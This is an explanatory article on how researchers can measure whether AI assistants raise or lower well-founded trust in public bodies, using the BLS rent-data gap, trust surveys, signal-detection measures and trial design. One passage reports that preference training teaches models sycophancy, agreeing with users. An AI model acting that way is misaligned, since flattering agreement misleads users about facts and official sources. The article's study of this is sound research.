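# Measuring Whether AI Assistants Raise or Lower Trust in Legitimate Institutions

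## Trust, trustworthiness and legitimate institutions

People increasingly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about vaccines, elections and official statistics. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, 11% said they got information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. Researchers have begun to measure how the assistants' answers affect people's trust in the public bodies whose claims they pass on. A rise or fall in trust is good if it brings people's trust closer to how reliable the body is. Reliability differs between public bodies, and the same body may be more reliable on one matter than on another.

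### A question about inflation

Suppose that in March 2026 someone in the United States asked an assistant, "Can I believe the official inflation figure?" The question is partly about whether prices rose by about as much as the published number, and partly about whether to trust the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the Consumer Price Index and published the figure. Anyone who accepts the assistant's reply also trusts the assistant to have found the right documents and reported them fairly.

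These can differ, and in March 2026 there was good reason for them to. A lapse in federal funding had kept BLS from collecting any rents for October 2025. The agency divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, so its latest rents for the October panel dated from April. Following its standing procedure for such gaps, BLS copied the April rents into October, and the rent index showed no change between September and October. BLS then calculated the index for later months from that unchanged level. In a May 2026 article, Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS recalculated the index using other ways of filling the gap. The published annual rise in rents for March 2026 was 2.56%, while the alternatives gave between 2.81% and 3.11%. In April the agency surveyed the panel again, and all versions of the index returned to nearly the same level.

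A careful person could have doubted the number, or at least its rent component, and still trusted the agency. BLS applied a method it had already documented, and said that annual changes would run low and that the distortion would end in April. Bowman and Brown explain that a last-minute change of method could have looked like manipulation. The return to the same level in April is weak evidence of honesty, since it follows largely from how the index works. The agency gave stronger evidence by disclosing the problem and later publishing figures that its critics could use against it.

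People can misplace their trust in an assistant even when their trust in institutions is justified. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer questions about business, housing and workers' rights. According to its answers, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal. A landlord who acted on this would have been wrong to trust the chatbot, but the law and the courts were as reliable as before. Because the city ran the chatbot, a resident who discovered the error also had some reason to think less of the city. People should be less likely to blame the government for a commercial assistant's errors.

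Institutional trust is a person's willingness to rely on what an institution says or does. Trustworthiness is how reliable, competent and honest the institution is on the matter in question. A legitimate institution is a public body that holds its authority lawfully and answers to courts, voters or professional standards. Legitimacy does not guarantee trustworthiness, because a legitimate institution can still publish a wrong number.

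The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shows why it helps to distinguish legitimacy from trustworthiness. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025) linked new questions about the index's reliability to the president's removal of the BLS commissioner and to a budget proposal that would further reduce the agency's staff. The removal and the proposal left the agency's lawful authority intact, but they bear on its trustworthiness, since a dismissal may put pressure on the next commissioner and a smaller staff may collect poorer data. However, the dismissed commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, said in early 2026 that people should still trust BLS data. Her view is useful evidence because she has little reason to flatter the administration that dismissed her. *Trust in Numbers*, from the newsletter stayathomemacro, quotes her as explaining that the same career staff run the agency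 and have promised to speak up loudly about any interference.

### Well-placed trust

In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She rejects the assumption, common in public discussion, that trust has declined and that somebody should rebuild it. More trust is a poor aim, she argues, because people can trust too much, as the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. Trusting well takes judgement about whether a person or body is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant respect. If asked whether they trust schoolteachers, sensible people would reply, "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

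She also objects to the word "rebuild", because other people give trust and an institution cannot build it for itself. An institution can only be trustworthy and give others usable evidence that it is, preferably by agreeing to bear some loss if it fails, as a shop does when it promises to accept returns without questions.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a similar idea a more exact form, for machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow, since an operator can trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Willingness to rely falls between the two. Calibration is the fit between trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed overtrust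 when they trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability distrust, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Two further parts of their account, resolution and specificity, matter for public bodies. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts official statistics almost equally whether the agency surveyed all its panels or missed one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or period. A person with high specificity would have trusted the BLS rent index a little less from October 2025 to March 2026 and restored that trust in April, without changing their view of figures the gap did not affect.

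Trust calibration applies to institutions as well as machines. For institutions, it means the match between a person's trust in a source and that source's trustworthiness, topic by topic. Trustworthiness is harder to assess in an institution, though. An engineer can run a controller a thousand times and count the failures, but a statistical agency's trustworthiness includes its honesty, which nobody can count that way, and a citizen who relies on a wrong figure may never find out.

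### Why people cannot simply check

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe a proposition because they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it without long training, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it, so they cannot avoid relying on trust by looking at the evidence for themselves. If such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

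Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who analysed some 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Similarly, a person checking a price index could not realistically survey rents across the 32 areas in the BLS calculation. Hardwig argues that people who insisted on checking everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than those who deferred.

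Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. These objections matter more coming from laypeople than from fellow experts, who can find the bias by testing the argument directly. When experts disagree and the layperson can't rank them, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on a non-rational basis.

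A weak point in Hardwig's argument is his claim that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, not evidence for the proposition itself. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects that claim but keeps Hardwig's point about how much experts depend on one another. The dispute matters in practice because, if an agency's track record is evidence for its latest figure, ordinary people can adjust their trust on evidence without becoming statisticians, which is roughly what O'Neill asks of them.

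Hardwig's exceptions also help separate reasonable attitudes from automatic ones. Reflexive deference means accepting a statement because an official source made it, and reflexive scepticism means doubting it for that same reason. Both disregard evidence and track record. An example of reflexive deference is a tenant who in March 2026 took 2.56% as the true rise in rents because BLS had published it, and who dismissed the news that the October rents were missing. A shopper who concludes that inflation must be higher than the published rate because the government published it is reflexively sceptical.

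The shopper's conclusion could even be right. In early 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 59% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans believed the government underestimated inflation. The official series did understate annual rent inflation at that time. Some of those Democrats may have known about the missing rents and others may have just disliked the administration, but the poll does not distinguish between them. Whether deference or scepticism is reflexive depends on the reasons for it, so researchers need to know both whether people can tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones (discernment) and whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting statements in general (response bias).

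### Where public trust stands

In a July and August 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 44% of US adults trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust was 11%, down from 18% in 2024. This was the largest fall among the 15 information sources in the survey, according to *America's public data has a trust problem* (2026) by USAFacts, the data non-profit that funded the survey. On inflation and the cost of living, the share with high trust in federal information fell from 26% to 18%.

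Trust changed much more within each party. The table shows the share of each group with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies.

| | 2020 (Trump in office) | 2024 (Biden in office) | 2026 (Trump in office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| All adults | 50% | 48% | 44% |

The four-point fall among all adults since 2024 could be sampling error, but the party swings of 23 and 31 points are too large for that, since the margin of error for each party was about six points in 2026. Republicans mostly moved from little trust to moderate trust, and the share with high trust only rose from 8% to 9%. Among Democrats, high trust fell from 30% to 12%.

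These shifts in trust are hard to explain by changes in the agencies' reliability, which should have moved both parties in the same direction. Instead, Democrats lost trust while Republicans gained it. The turning points also fit changes of president. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republican mistrust of government information rose under Biden and fell after Trump returned, while Democratic mistrust did the reverse. Respondents also seem to have the president in mind. In the AP-NORC survey, 55% said the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence over federal information, while 26% said the same of agency employees' beliefs.

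But which party governs cannot be the whole explanation, because in September 2020, with Trump in office, Democrats still trusted federal agencies somewhat more than Republicans did. Something else has changed since. Partisanship may have hardened, or the agencies may have given people new reasons to doubt them. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders note that thousands of people, including many statisticians, have left the federal workforce, and that experts have warned about data quality. Some of the Democratic decline may therefore be warranted. The opposite swings show that at least one party's trust is changing for reasons other than the agencies' reliability, but not whether that is true of Democrats, Republicans or both.

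Reported trust also depends on the topic and wording of the question. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in what the federal government says about vaccination recommendations and safety. Their reasons may differ, since people who object to recent changes in the advice and people who distrust vaccines would give the same answer. When SSRS (2026) asked whether people tend to trust federal *statistics*, 47% said yes, down from 53% a year earlier. Republicans (53%) and Democrats (50%) hardly differed. Perhaps people think less about politicians when asked about statistics than when asked about federal agencies.

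In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) complains that people answering pollsters average away the careful distinctions they make in life, and that they can express mistrust without consequence. She would look instead at what people do. The AP-NORC survey asked about one relevant behavior, and 62% of adults said they had used a federal government website to look something up, almost the same share as in 2024. But the question asked whether they had *ever* done so, which makes it a poor gauge of recent trust. O'Neill adds that using a service is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when people have no alternative.

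Trust in government is also low in other countries. OECD (2026) found that on average 40% of people in the surveyed member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had low or no trust. People tended to trust the police, the courts and the civil service significantly more, which again suggests that they think of the politicians in charge when asked about "the government". The United States did not take part, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans expressed high or moderately high trust when asked the same question, which would place the country 31st of 39.

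### From official claim to public trust

An assistant comes between the official claim and a person who already holds views of this kind. For example, when a user asks about an inflation figure published by BLS, the assistant may retrieve the press release, the agency's own account of the missing rents, or a commentator alleging manipulation, and leave out other sources. It may then state the figure flatly, attribute it to BLS, or add the problem with October. The user forms a belief about inflation and may or may not revise their view of BLS.

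An effect at one step may not produce the same effect at the next. An accurate answer about the missing rents might lower one user's belief in the March figure but raise their trust in the agency that disclosed the gap. For another user, the same answer might lower both. If researchers measured only trust in BLS before and after the conversation, they could record the change but not tell whether it came from the assistant's sources, its wording or the user's existing opinion of the president.

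## How to measure a change in trust and whether it is warranted

Researchers can measure how a conversation with an assistant affects someone's trust in a body such as BLS by asking about that trust, having the person judge particular statements, or observing what the person does afterwards. Any of these methods can show a change, but whether the change is warranted also depends on how accurate the official statements were, which trust surveys do not usually measure.

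### Survey questions, statement ratings and behaviour

Many surveys ask a general question about trust. In *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) asked people in the United States and Germany how much they trusted each institution on a list that included "The government", using a five-point scale. They also combined the answers about parliament, the judiciary, the police, the public sector and politicians into a broader score. People answered these questions consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 in the United States and 0.88 in Germany.

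A high alpha suggests that the questions measure a single thing, which survey researchers usually welcome. It also means that people who trust the police more than average tend to trust politicians more than average, although the two have very different jobs. A general feeling about the state would produce that pattern. If the question mostly measures this feeling, it will hardly register a well-founded doubt about one month's rents, and answers will swing with elections, as trust in federal agencies did among Democrats and Republicans.

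A question about one agency and one task comes closer to O'Neill's "To do what?" For example, researchers could ask how confident people are that the BLS figure for the annual rise in rents is within half a percentage point of the truth. But many respondents will never have thought about BLS, and they may work out an answer on the spot from their view of the government, or from the question's hint that the figure could be half a point out. Narrow questions also miss spillover. After reading about the missing rents, a user might trust the rent index as much as before but trust the unemployment figures less, so researchers also need to ask about some topics that the assistant did not discuss.

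Respondents can also rate single statements as true or false, or on a scale of accuracy. If researchers know which statements are accurate, they can score these ratings, which they cannot do with a general expression of trust. However, a person may believe a statement without trusting its source, such as when an official inflation figure matches their shopping bills. Researchers can separate belief from trust by showing everyone the statement but naming the agency to only a random half. The difference in acceptance between the halves is the effect of the agency's name.

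Behaviour matters most, and it does not always follow belief. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which pooled 42 studies of training against misinformation, found that the training reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations but did not significantly reduce people's intention to share it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which pooled 40 studies, found that willingness to share it fell by 0.23 standard deviations. Both sharing results concern what people said they would do. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, by Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, measured actual sharing in two field studies.

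In research on assistants, the obvious behaviours to record are checking a source and following advice, but people do each for different reasons. A user who opens the BLS press release after reading an assistant's answer may doubt the assistant, doubt BLS or want the table. Someone who follows advice to get a vaccine may do so because an employer requires it. These behaviours are most informative when researchers also record beliefs and can compare people who had different conversations.

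### Discernment and response bias

When people rate both accurate and inaccurate statements, researchers can separate changes in discernment from changes in response bias, which an average would mix together. The method comes from signal detection theory, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) explain how it applies to news in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. Accurate statements tend to seem more plausible than inaccurate ones, but the two sets overlap. A person accepts statements whose plausibility is above a certain cut-off. Discernment is the distance in plausibility between the two sets, and response bias depends on where the cut-off lies in relation to them.

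Let H be the share of accurate official statements that a person accepts, and F the share of inaccurate ones that the person accepts. The formulas, which Pfänder and Altay (2025) set out in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a d′ of zero means the person accepts accurate and inaccurate statements equally often. The value of c is negative when the person leans towards accepting statements and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

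Suppose that before using an assistant, people accept 70% of accurate official statements and 30% of inaccurate ones. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of three assistants. The average in the table is for a test in which half the statements are accurate.

| | H | F | Average acceptance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Assistant A | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
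| Assistant B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Assistant C | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

Only assistant B's users have become better at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones. Assistant A's users accept more of both kinds, and assistant C's users accept fewer of both. A researcher who looked only at average acceptance would miss this difference and would praise A for raising trust by 11 points, blame C for lowering it by 11 points and conclude that B had no effect.

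A and C are still not equally good, because the value of a general shift towards accepting or doubting an institution's statements depends on how reliable the institution is. If 95% of an agency's statements are accurate, people at baseline judge 70% of them correctly. A's users judge 79% correctly, almost as many as B's users (80%), while C's users manage only 59%. If only 20% of the statements are accurate, A's users judge 62% correctly and C's users 76%. So more acceptance can be warranted without any gain in discernment, provided the institution is reliable enough. However, a high share of correct judgements can hide serious mistakes. A person who accepted everything the 95%-accurate agency said would be right 95% of the time but would miss every one of its errors, including any that were dangerous.

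A change in c does not necessarily mean that people have moved their cut-off. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that c also changes if all the statements seem more or less plausible than before. An assistant might make users demand less evidence from BLS, or it might make everything BLS publishes look better supported, and researchers could not tell which from c alone. The d′ formula is also limited because it assumes that plausibility follows bell curves of equal width for accurate and inaccurate statements.

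If people rate statements on a scale, researchers can avoid that assumption with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. They treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off, plot H against F for each, and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen accurate statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives an area of 0.5.

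### The dispute over misinformation interventions

Much of the recent argument over these measures concerns a browser game called Bad News. Players pose as spreaders of misinformation and learn six common techniques, such as impersonating people and promoting conspiracy theories. The designers compare the game to a vaccine because they think a weak dose of misinformation should help people resist the real thing. In early evaluations, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, which the designers took as evidence that it worked.

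Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied ROC analysis to data from five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from fake ones.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, with new data. Four teams of psychology students each repeated an earlier experiment in which people rated tweets, played either Bad News or the puzzle game Tetris, and rated the tweets again. The original had used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so the teams used 24 false and eight true. Among the Bad News players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but across all 353 participants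 there was no sign of better discernment. If the teams had tested only false tweets, all four would have reported successful replications.

Other interventions can have this effect too. *Helping people spot misinformation* cites experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) as independent evidence. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions lowered belief in true claims, and many also lowered belief in false ones. The results in Hong Kong were not significant. Fact-checks did improve discernment in the United States. Most of the interventions had no effect on participants' reported trust in the government, scientists, journalists and others, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the fall in belief.

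Researchers who favour inoculation replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical or more credulous in general.

Stafford finds this analysis impressive but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, pooling them will not remove it. For example, their false headlines might have clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging real news. Stafford therefore thinks 33 similar studies should not count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary study. The analysis still made Stafford more inclined to believe that inoculation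 works.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another pooled analysis, reached the opposite conclusion using individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they believed but no more discerning. Paying people improved their discernment and didn't change their response bias. The 42-study analysis, by contrast, found that inoculation raised belief in accurate information by 0.20 standard deviations. The choice of statistics can't fully explain these conflicts, because the 30-experiment and 33-experiment analyses both used signal detection. The selection of studies, and of the headlines within them, probably matters more.

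Two experiments provide direct evidence that headlines can matter this much. In the first, with 1,002 people in India, discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations after people played Bad News, an unusually large gain. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the gain may have come from the second set being easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the procedure with 150 people of Indian nationality but swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or response bias. Their sample was big enough to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.10.

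Inoculation can probably improve discernment with some materials, but it's unclear how far this extends to ordinary news. Combining training with practice looks more promising. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, as reported by Seabrooke and colleagues) describes an experiment with 2,558 people. Discernment rose among those who played the game Bad News and then did exercises with feedback, but the gain was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations. Discernment did not change significantly among those who only played.

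In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend using discernment as the main outcome, then looking at true and false items separately to see where any change came from. The second step is necessary because very different interventions can have the same effect on discernment. One might raise belief in true items a lot and in false items a little, while another lowers belief in false items a lot and in true items a little. The paper also recommends that researchers say in advance how they weigh disbelieving true items against believing false ones. Treating these errors as equal is a choice, and Guay and colleagues suggest that belief in true items might deserve more weight because people see far more true news than false.

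Their usual measure of discernment is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Seabrooke and colleagues object that this difference still mixes discernment with response bias, and the worked example supports them. At baseline, H minus F is 0.40. If people keep the same d′ but become much more accepting, with c at −1, H rises to 0.94 and F to 0.68. The difference drops to 0.25, although their discernment has not changed. The distortion is minor for small shifts, but researchers should use d′ or the ROC curve when an assistant greatly raises or lowers acceptance.

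A single value of c can also hide two opposite biases. A person who accepts nearly every official statement that suits their politics and rejects nearly every one that does not might appear unbiased on average. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes earlier work on Covid-19 vaccines in which researchers measured response bias separately for statements for and against vaccination. The difference between the two biases predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than discernment did. In *The Role of News Consumption in (Mis)Information Identification*, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) similarly used statements favourable and unfavourable to Russia in a survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries. They found that people who relied on newspapers had better discernment on both kinds of statement.

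Testing an intervention on statements from both sides of an issue can change the conclusion about its effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people judged true and false statements that supported climate action and true and false statements that favoured delay. Training focused on accuracy made them better at recognising false statements that favoured delay but had no detectable effect on how well they judged the other three kinds. A test of an assistant's effect on trust in government should likewise include official statements that each party likes and official statements that it dislikes.

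### Designing a trial

Even a good measure of trust can't show what caused a change. To find the cause, researchers need to randomly assign people, for instance, to discuss official inflation figures with an assistant or to have some other conversation. Otherwise, people who already distrust the Bureau of Labor Statistics might choose different assistants from those who trust it, or ask more hostile questions.

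The comparison group should have an active placebo, such as an equally long conversation with the same assistant about cooking. Then any difference between the groups is due to the subject matter and not to chatting with a fluent, polite machine. To test whether the conversation adds anything to the official text, another group could read the BLS press release.

In the Bad News experiments, the control group played Tetris as an active placebo. In the four student replications, even the Tetris players became slightly stricter when they rated the tweets again. In an earlier experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, the control group's response bias shifted by 0.55 standard deviations. Rating the same mostly false items twice probably made people more suspicious of the news, since Tetris is unlikely to have done so. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed that shift to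 the intervention.

Researchers should measure trust and discernment before and after the conversation, using a different set of statements each time and swapping the order of the sets for half the participants. They should then follow up some weeks later. When Hoes and colleagues followed up their American participants after a week, all the effects had disappeared. But in the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, gains in discernment and a stricter criterion became evident after three to four weeks. An immediate test could therefore overstate or understate the lasting effects.

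The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they finished the conversation. People who dislike what an assistant tells them about vaccines may close the window. If researchers drop them, the remaining users will be those who found the answer agreeable, and the assistant will seem to have raised trust more than it did. Graham and colleagues excluded participants who did not answer every question, which reduced their sample from 422 to 353. Such losses may be harmless if they are similar across groups, but researchers can only check this if they keep following the people who stop.

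Trials of this kind need to be large, because one conversation is unlikely to change trust in an institution very much. With two groups of equal size, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

In this formula, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, not d′. Detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.05 standard deviations is a change of 2.5 percentage points. That is small for one conversation but could matter if an assistant has the same effect on millions of users.

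Measuring trust at the start of the trial as well as at the end considerably reduces the number of people needed. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for a fairly stable attitude, the sample falls from 6,300 to about 3,200 people per group. Subtracting the first answer from the second saves less, and when the correlation is below 0.5 it requires a larger sample than using no baseline at all. If 80% of people answer the follow-up survey, the trial needs to start with about 4,000 per group to end with 3,200.

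More participants cannot make up for too few statements. Hoes and colleagues used three true statements and two false ones. With three true statements, a person's H can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1, so that person's d′ often can't be calculated without a correction. If 6,000 people rate five statements, researchers also learn a lot about those five but little about official statements in general. Guay and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty so that it accounts for variation between headlines as well as between people, which only works well with a good number of headlines.

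### What panel studies can add

Even a good trial usually covers one or two conversations in an artificial setting. Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can follow ordinary habits over months. Borukhson and colleagues studied news and social media rather than assistants, but panel studies of assistants will face the same difficulties.

The survey ran every two weeks from May 2024 to early February 2025, with 16,679 participants in the United States and 11,277 in Germany. People who often got news from established broadcasters and newspapers trusted the government more. The pattern for social media was weaker and differed between countries. In Germany, using social media more for news was associated with lower trust. In the United States, it was associated with slightly higher trust among people who also followed traditional media daily and slightly lower trust among those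 who rarely did. All these differences were small. Average trust differed by at most 0.05 between the least and most frequent users of social media, on a scale from 0 to 1 where adjacent answer options are 0.25 apart.

Such figures cannot show whether social media lowers trust or distrustful people turn to social media. To find out which came first, the researchers used data from people who had answered at least three times, four to six weeks apart. Their statistical model separates lasting differences between people from changes within the same person. It then estimates whether people use more social media than usual after their trust has fallen below its usual level, and whether their trust falls below that level after they use more social media than usual.

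The researchers had expected social media use to precede changes in trust. In Germany the links ran in both directions, but the stronger one was from low trust to later social media use. It faded when the surveys were three months or more apart. In the United States they found almost no links. They consider this a fairly robust null result, but the American panel had only 419 people, with an average age of 60, compared with 1,649 people in Germany. The researchers count 0.07 as a medium effect in such a model. Detecting even a simple correlation of that size takes about 1,600 people, so the American panel could easily have missed a medium effect.

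The model could also show low trust preceding social media use even if one had no effect on the other. For example, a political scandal could lower a person's trust this month and send them to social media for news next month. Borukhson and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a single event is unlikely to explain their result, because participants' answers were spread over the whole period and the associations stayed much the same throughout. This argument applies to national events but not to changes in individual lives, such as losing a job.

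The German result suggests that simple surveys could mislead researchers about how assistants affect trust. If a poll finds that heavy users of a particular assistant distrust health agencies, those users may have distrusted the agencies before they chose the assistant. Researchers could combine the strengths of both designs by giving a random part of a panel free access to an assistant and following everyone for a year.

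### Deciding which official statements are accurate

All the measures above, including H and F, depend on knowing which official statements are accurate, so labeling mistakes affect the results. Suppose researchers mislabel one in ten accurate statements as inaccurate and one in ten inaccurate ones as accurate. Assistant B's users, who really accept 80% of accurate statements and 20% of inaccurate ones, will appear to accept 74% and 26%, and their measured d′ will fall from 1.68 to 1.29.

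Random mistakes like these make discernment look worse than it is, but mistakes that favour the institution do more harm. If researchers treat whatever BLS publishes as accurate, a person who doubted the 2.56% rise in rents for March 2026 because they knew about the missing October data loses a mark, while a person who accepted it without thinking gains one. The study would then count reflexive deference as discernment. If researchers score answers against the institution's current position, the right answer also changes whenever the position does, as it did when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025.

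Expert panels can judge statements on almost any subject, including recent ones. But experts often depend on the same agencies. Few economists, for example, could estimate national rents without official data. Hardwig makes the general point that experts rely heavily on one another's work. They may also share the agency's assumptions or have political views about it. It helps if the experts come from different institutions, judge each statement without knowing who made it, and record their confidence before discussing it. If they still disagree, researchers should leave the statement out of the main score, since neither accepting nor rejecting it is clearly an error. This removes many of the statements people most want an assistant's help with.

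Later revisions depend less on anyone's opinion. Statistical agencies often publish an early estimate and revise it when more data arrive, so researchers can compare the two figures. However, the later figure usually comes from the same agency and cannot reveal an error that the agency repeats. Some doubtful figures are also never revised. Bowman and Brown's recalculation of the rent index gave a range of alternatives, not a single corrected number. It is also unfair to mark someone down for believing an early estimate that was the best available at the time. A fairer test is whether the person's confidence matched the uncertainty in the estimate. Researchers can assess this by asking for ranges and checking how often the final figures fall inside them.

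Settled test items, on which the evidence has been clear for years, are the easiest to score, but people may already know the answers. In the first evaluation of the game Bad News, the true headlines had received so much media coverage that people rated their reliability close to the maximum before playing, so the game's effect on discernment couldn't be measured properly. An assistant's effect would be just as hard to measure. Settled items also reveal little about how people handle new claims during an epidemic or a disputed count.

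Inaccurate official statements are especially hard to find. A reliable agency makes few clear errors, and the well-known ones became known because somebody exposed them. Researchers who study misinformation often write their own false claims, but if they attribute one to BLS, a participant who rejects it may have realized that BLS never said it. That shows good judgement about BLS but doesn't show whether the participant would catch a real mistake. The invented claim could also damage trust in the agency unless the researchers explain the deception afterwards.

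A reasonable compromise is to base the main score on settled items, including real official errors, that a pilot test has shown to be neither too easy nor too hard. Researchers can then analyse revised figures and expert-judged statements separately. If an assistant improves discernment on settled items but not on revised figures, it may be teaching people known answers without helping them judge new claims. Researchers should also publish every statement, the reason for its score and the individual ratings, so that people who dispute the scoring can repeat the analysis using their own scoring. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could test the claims about Bad News because they had the ratings from the earlier studies.

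## How an assistant weighs official sources and words its answer

When someone asks an assistant how much US rents rose in the year to March 2026, the answer depends on what the model learned in training, what a web search finds, which document the model follows if two disagree, and how it words the result. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, so they know more about where an answer can go wrong than about how often it does.

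### What training and retrieval supply

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This teaches it facts, and probably also people's habits of trusting some sources more than others. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its own answers. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that people tend to rank agreeable answers higher, which teaches models sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Developers can also give the model standing instructions for political questions, or filter an answer before the user sees it. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these steps produced a particular answer.

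A model that finished training before BLS published the March rent figure cannot have learned it, so the assistant has to search for it. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether election questions triggered a web search, using more than 600 prompts about candidates, voting procedures, polls and key races. Anthropic also encourages users to check anything important with official sources. That is good advice for confirming an election date, which officials set, but not for finding out whether an official rent figure is right.

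A search can also return conflicting documents. The BLS release, Bowman and Brown's later recalculation and a commentator may each give a different figure for the rise in rents in March 2026.

### Which source wins a conflict

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name sways a model when two documents conflict. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers used fictional people, buildings, organisations and events so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting tables. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

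Each model received both tables and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to A, first without any sources and then with a source for each table. Source preference (SP) is the difference:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

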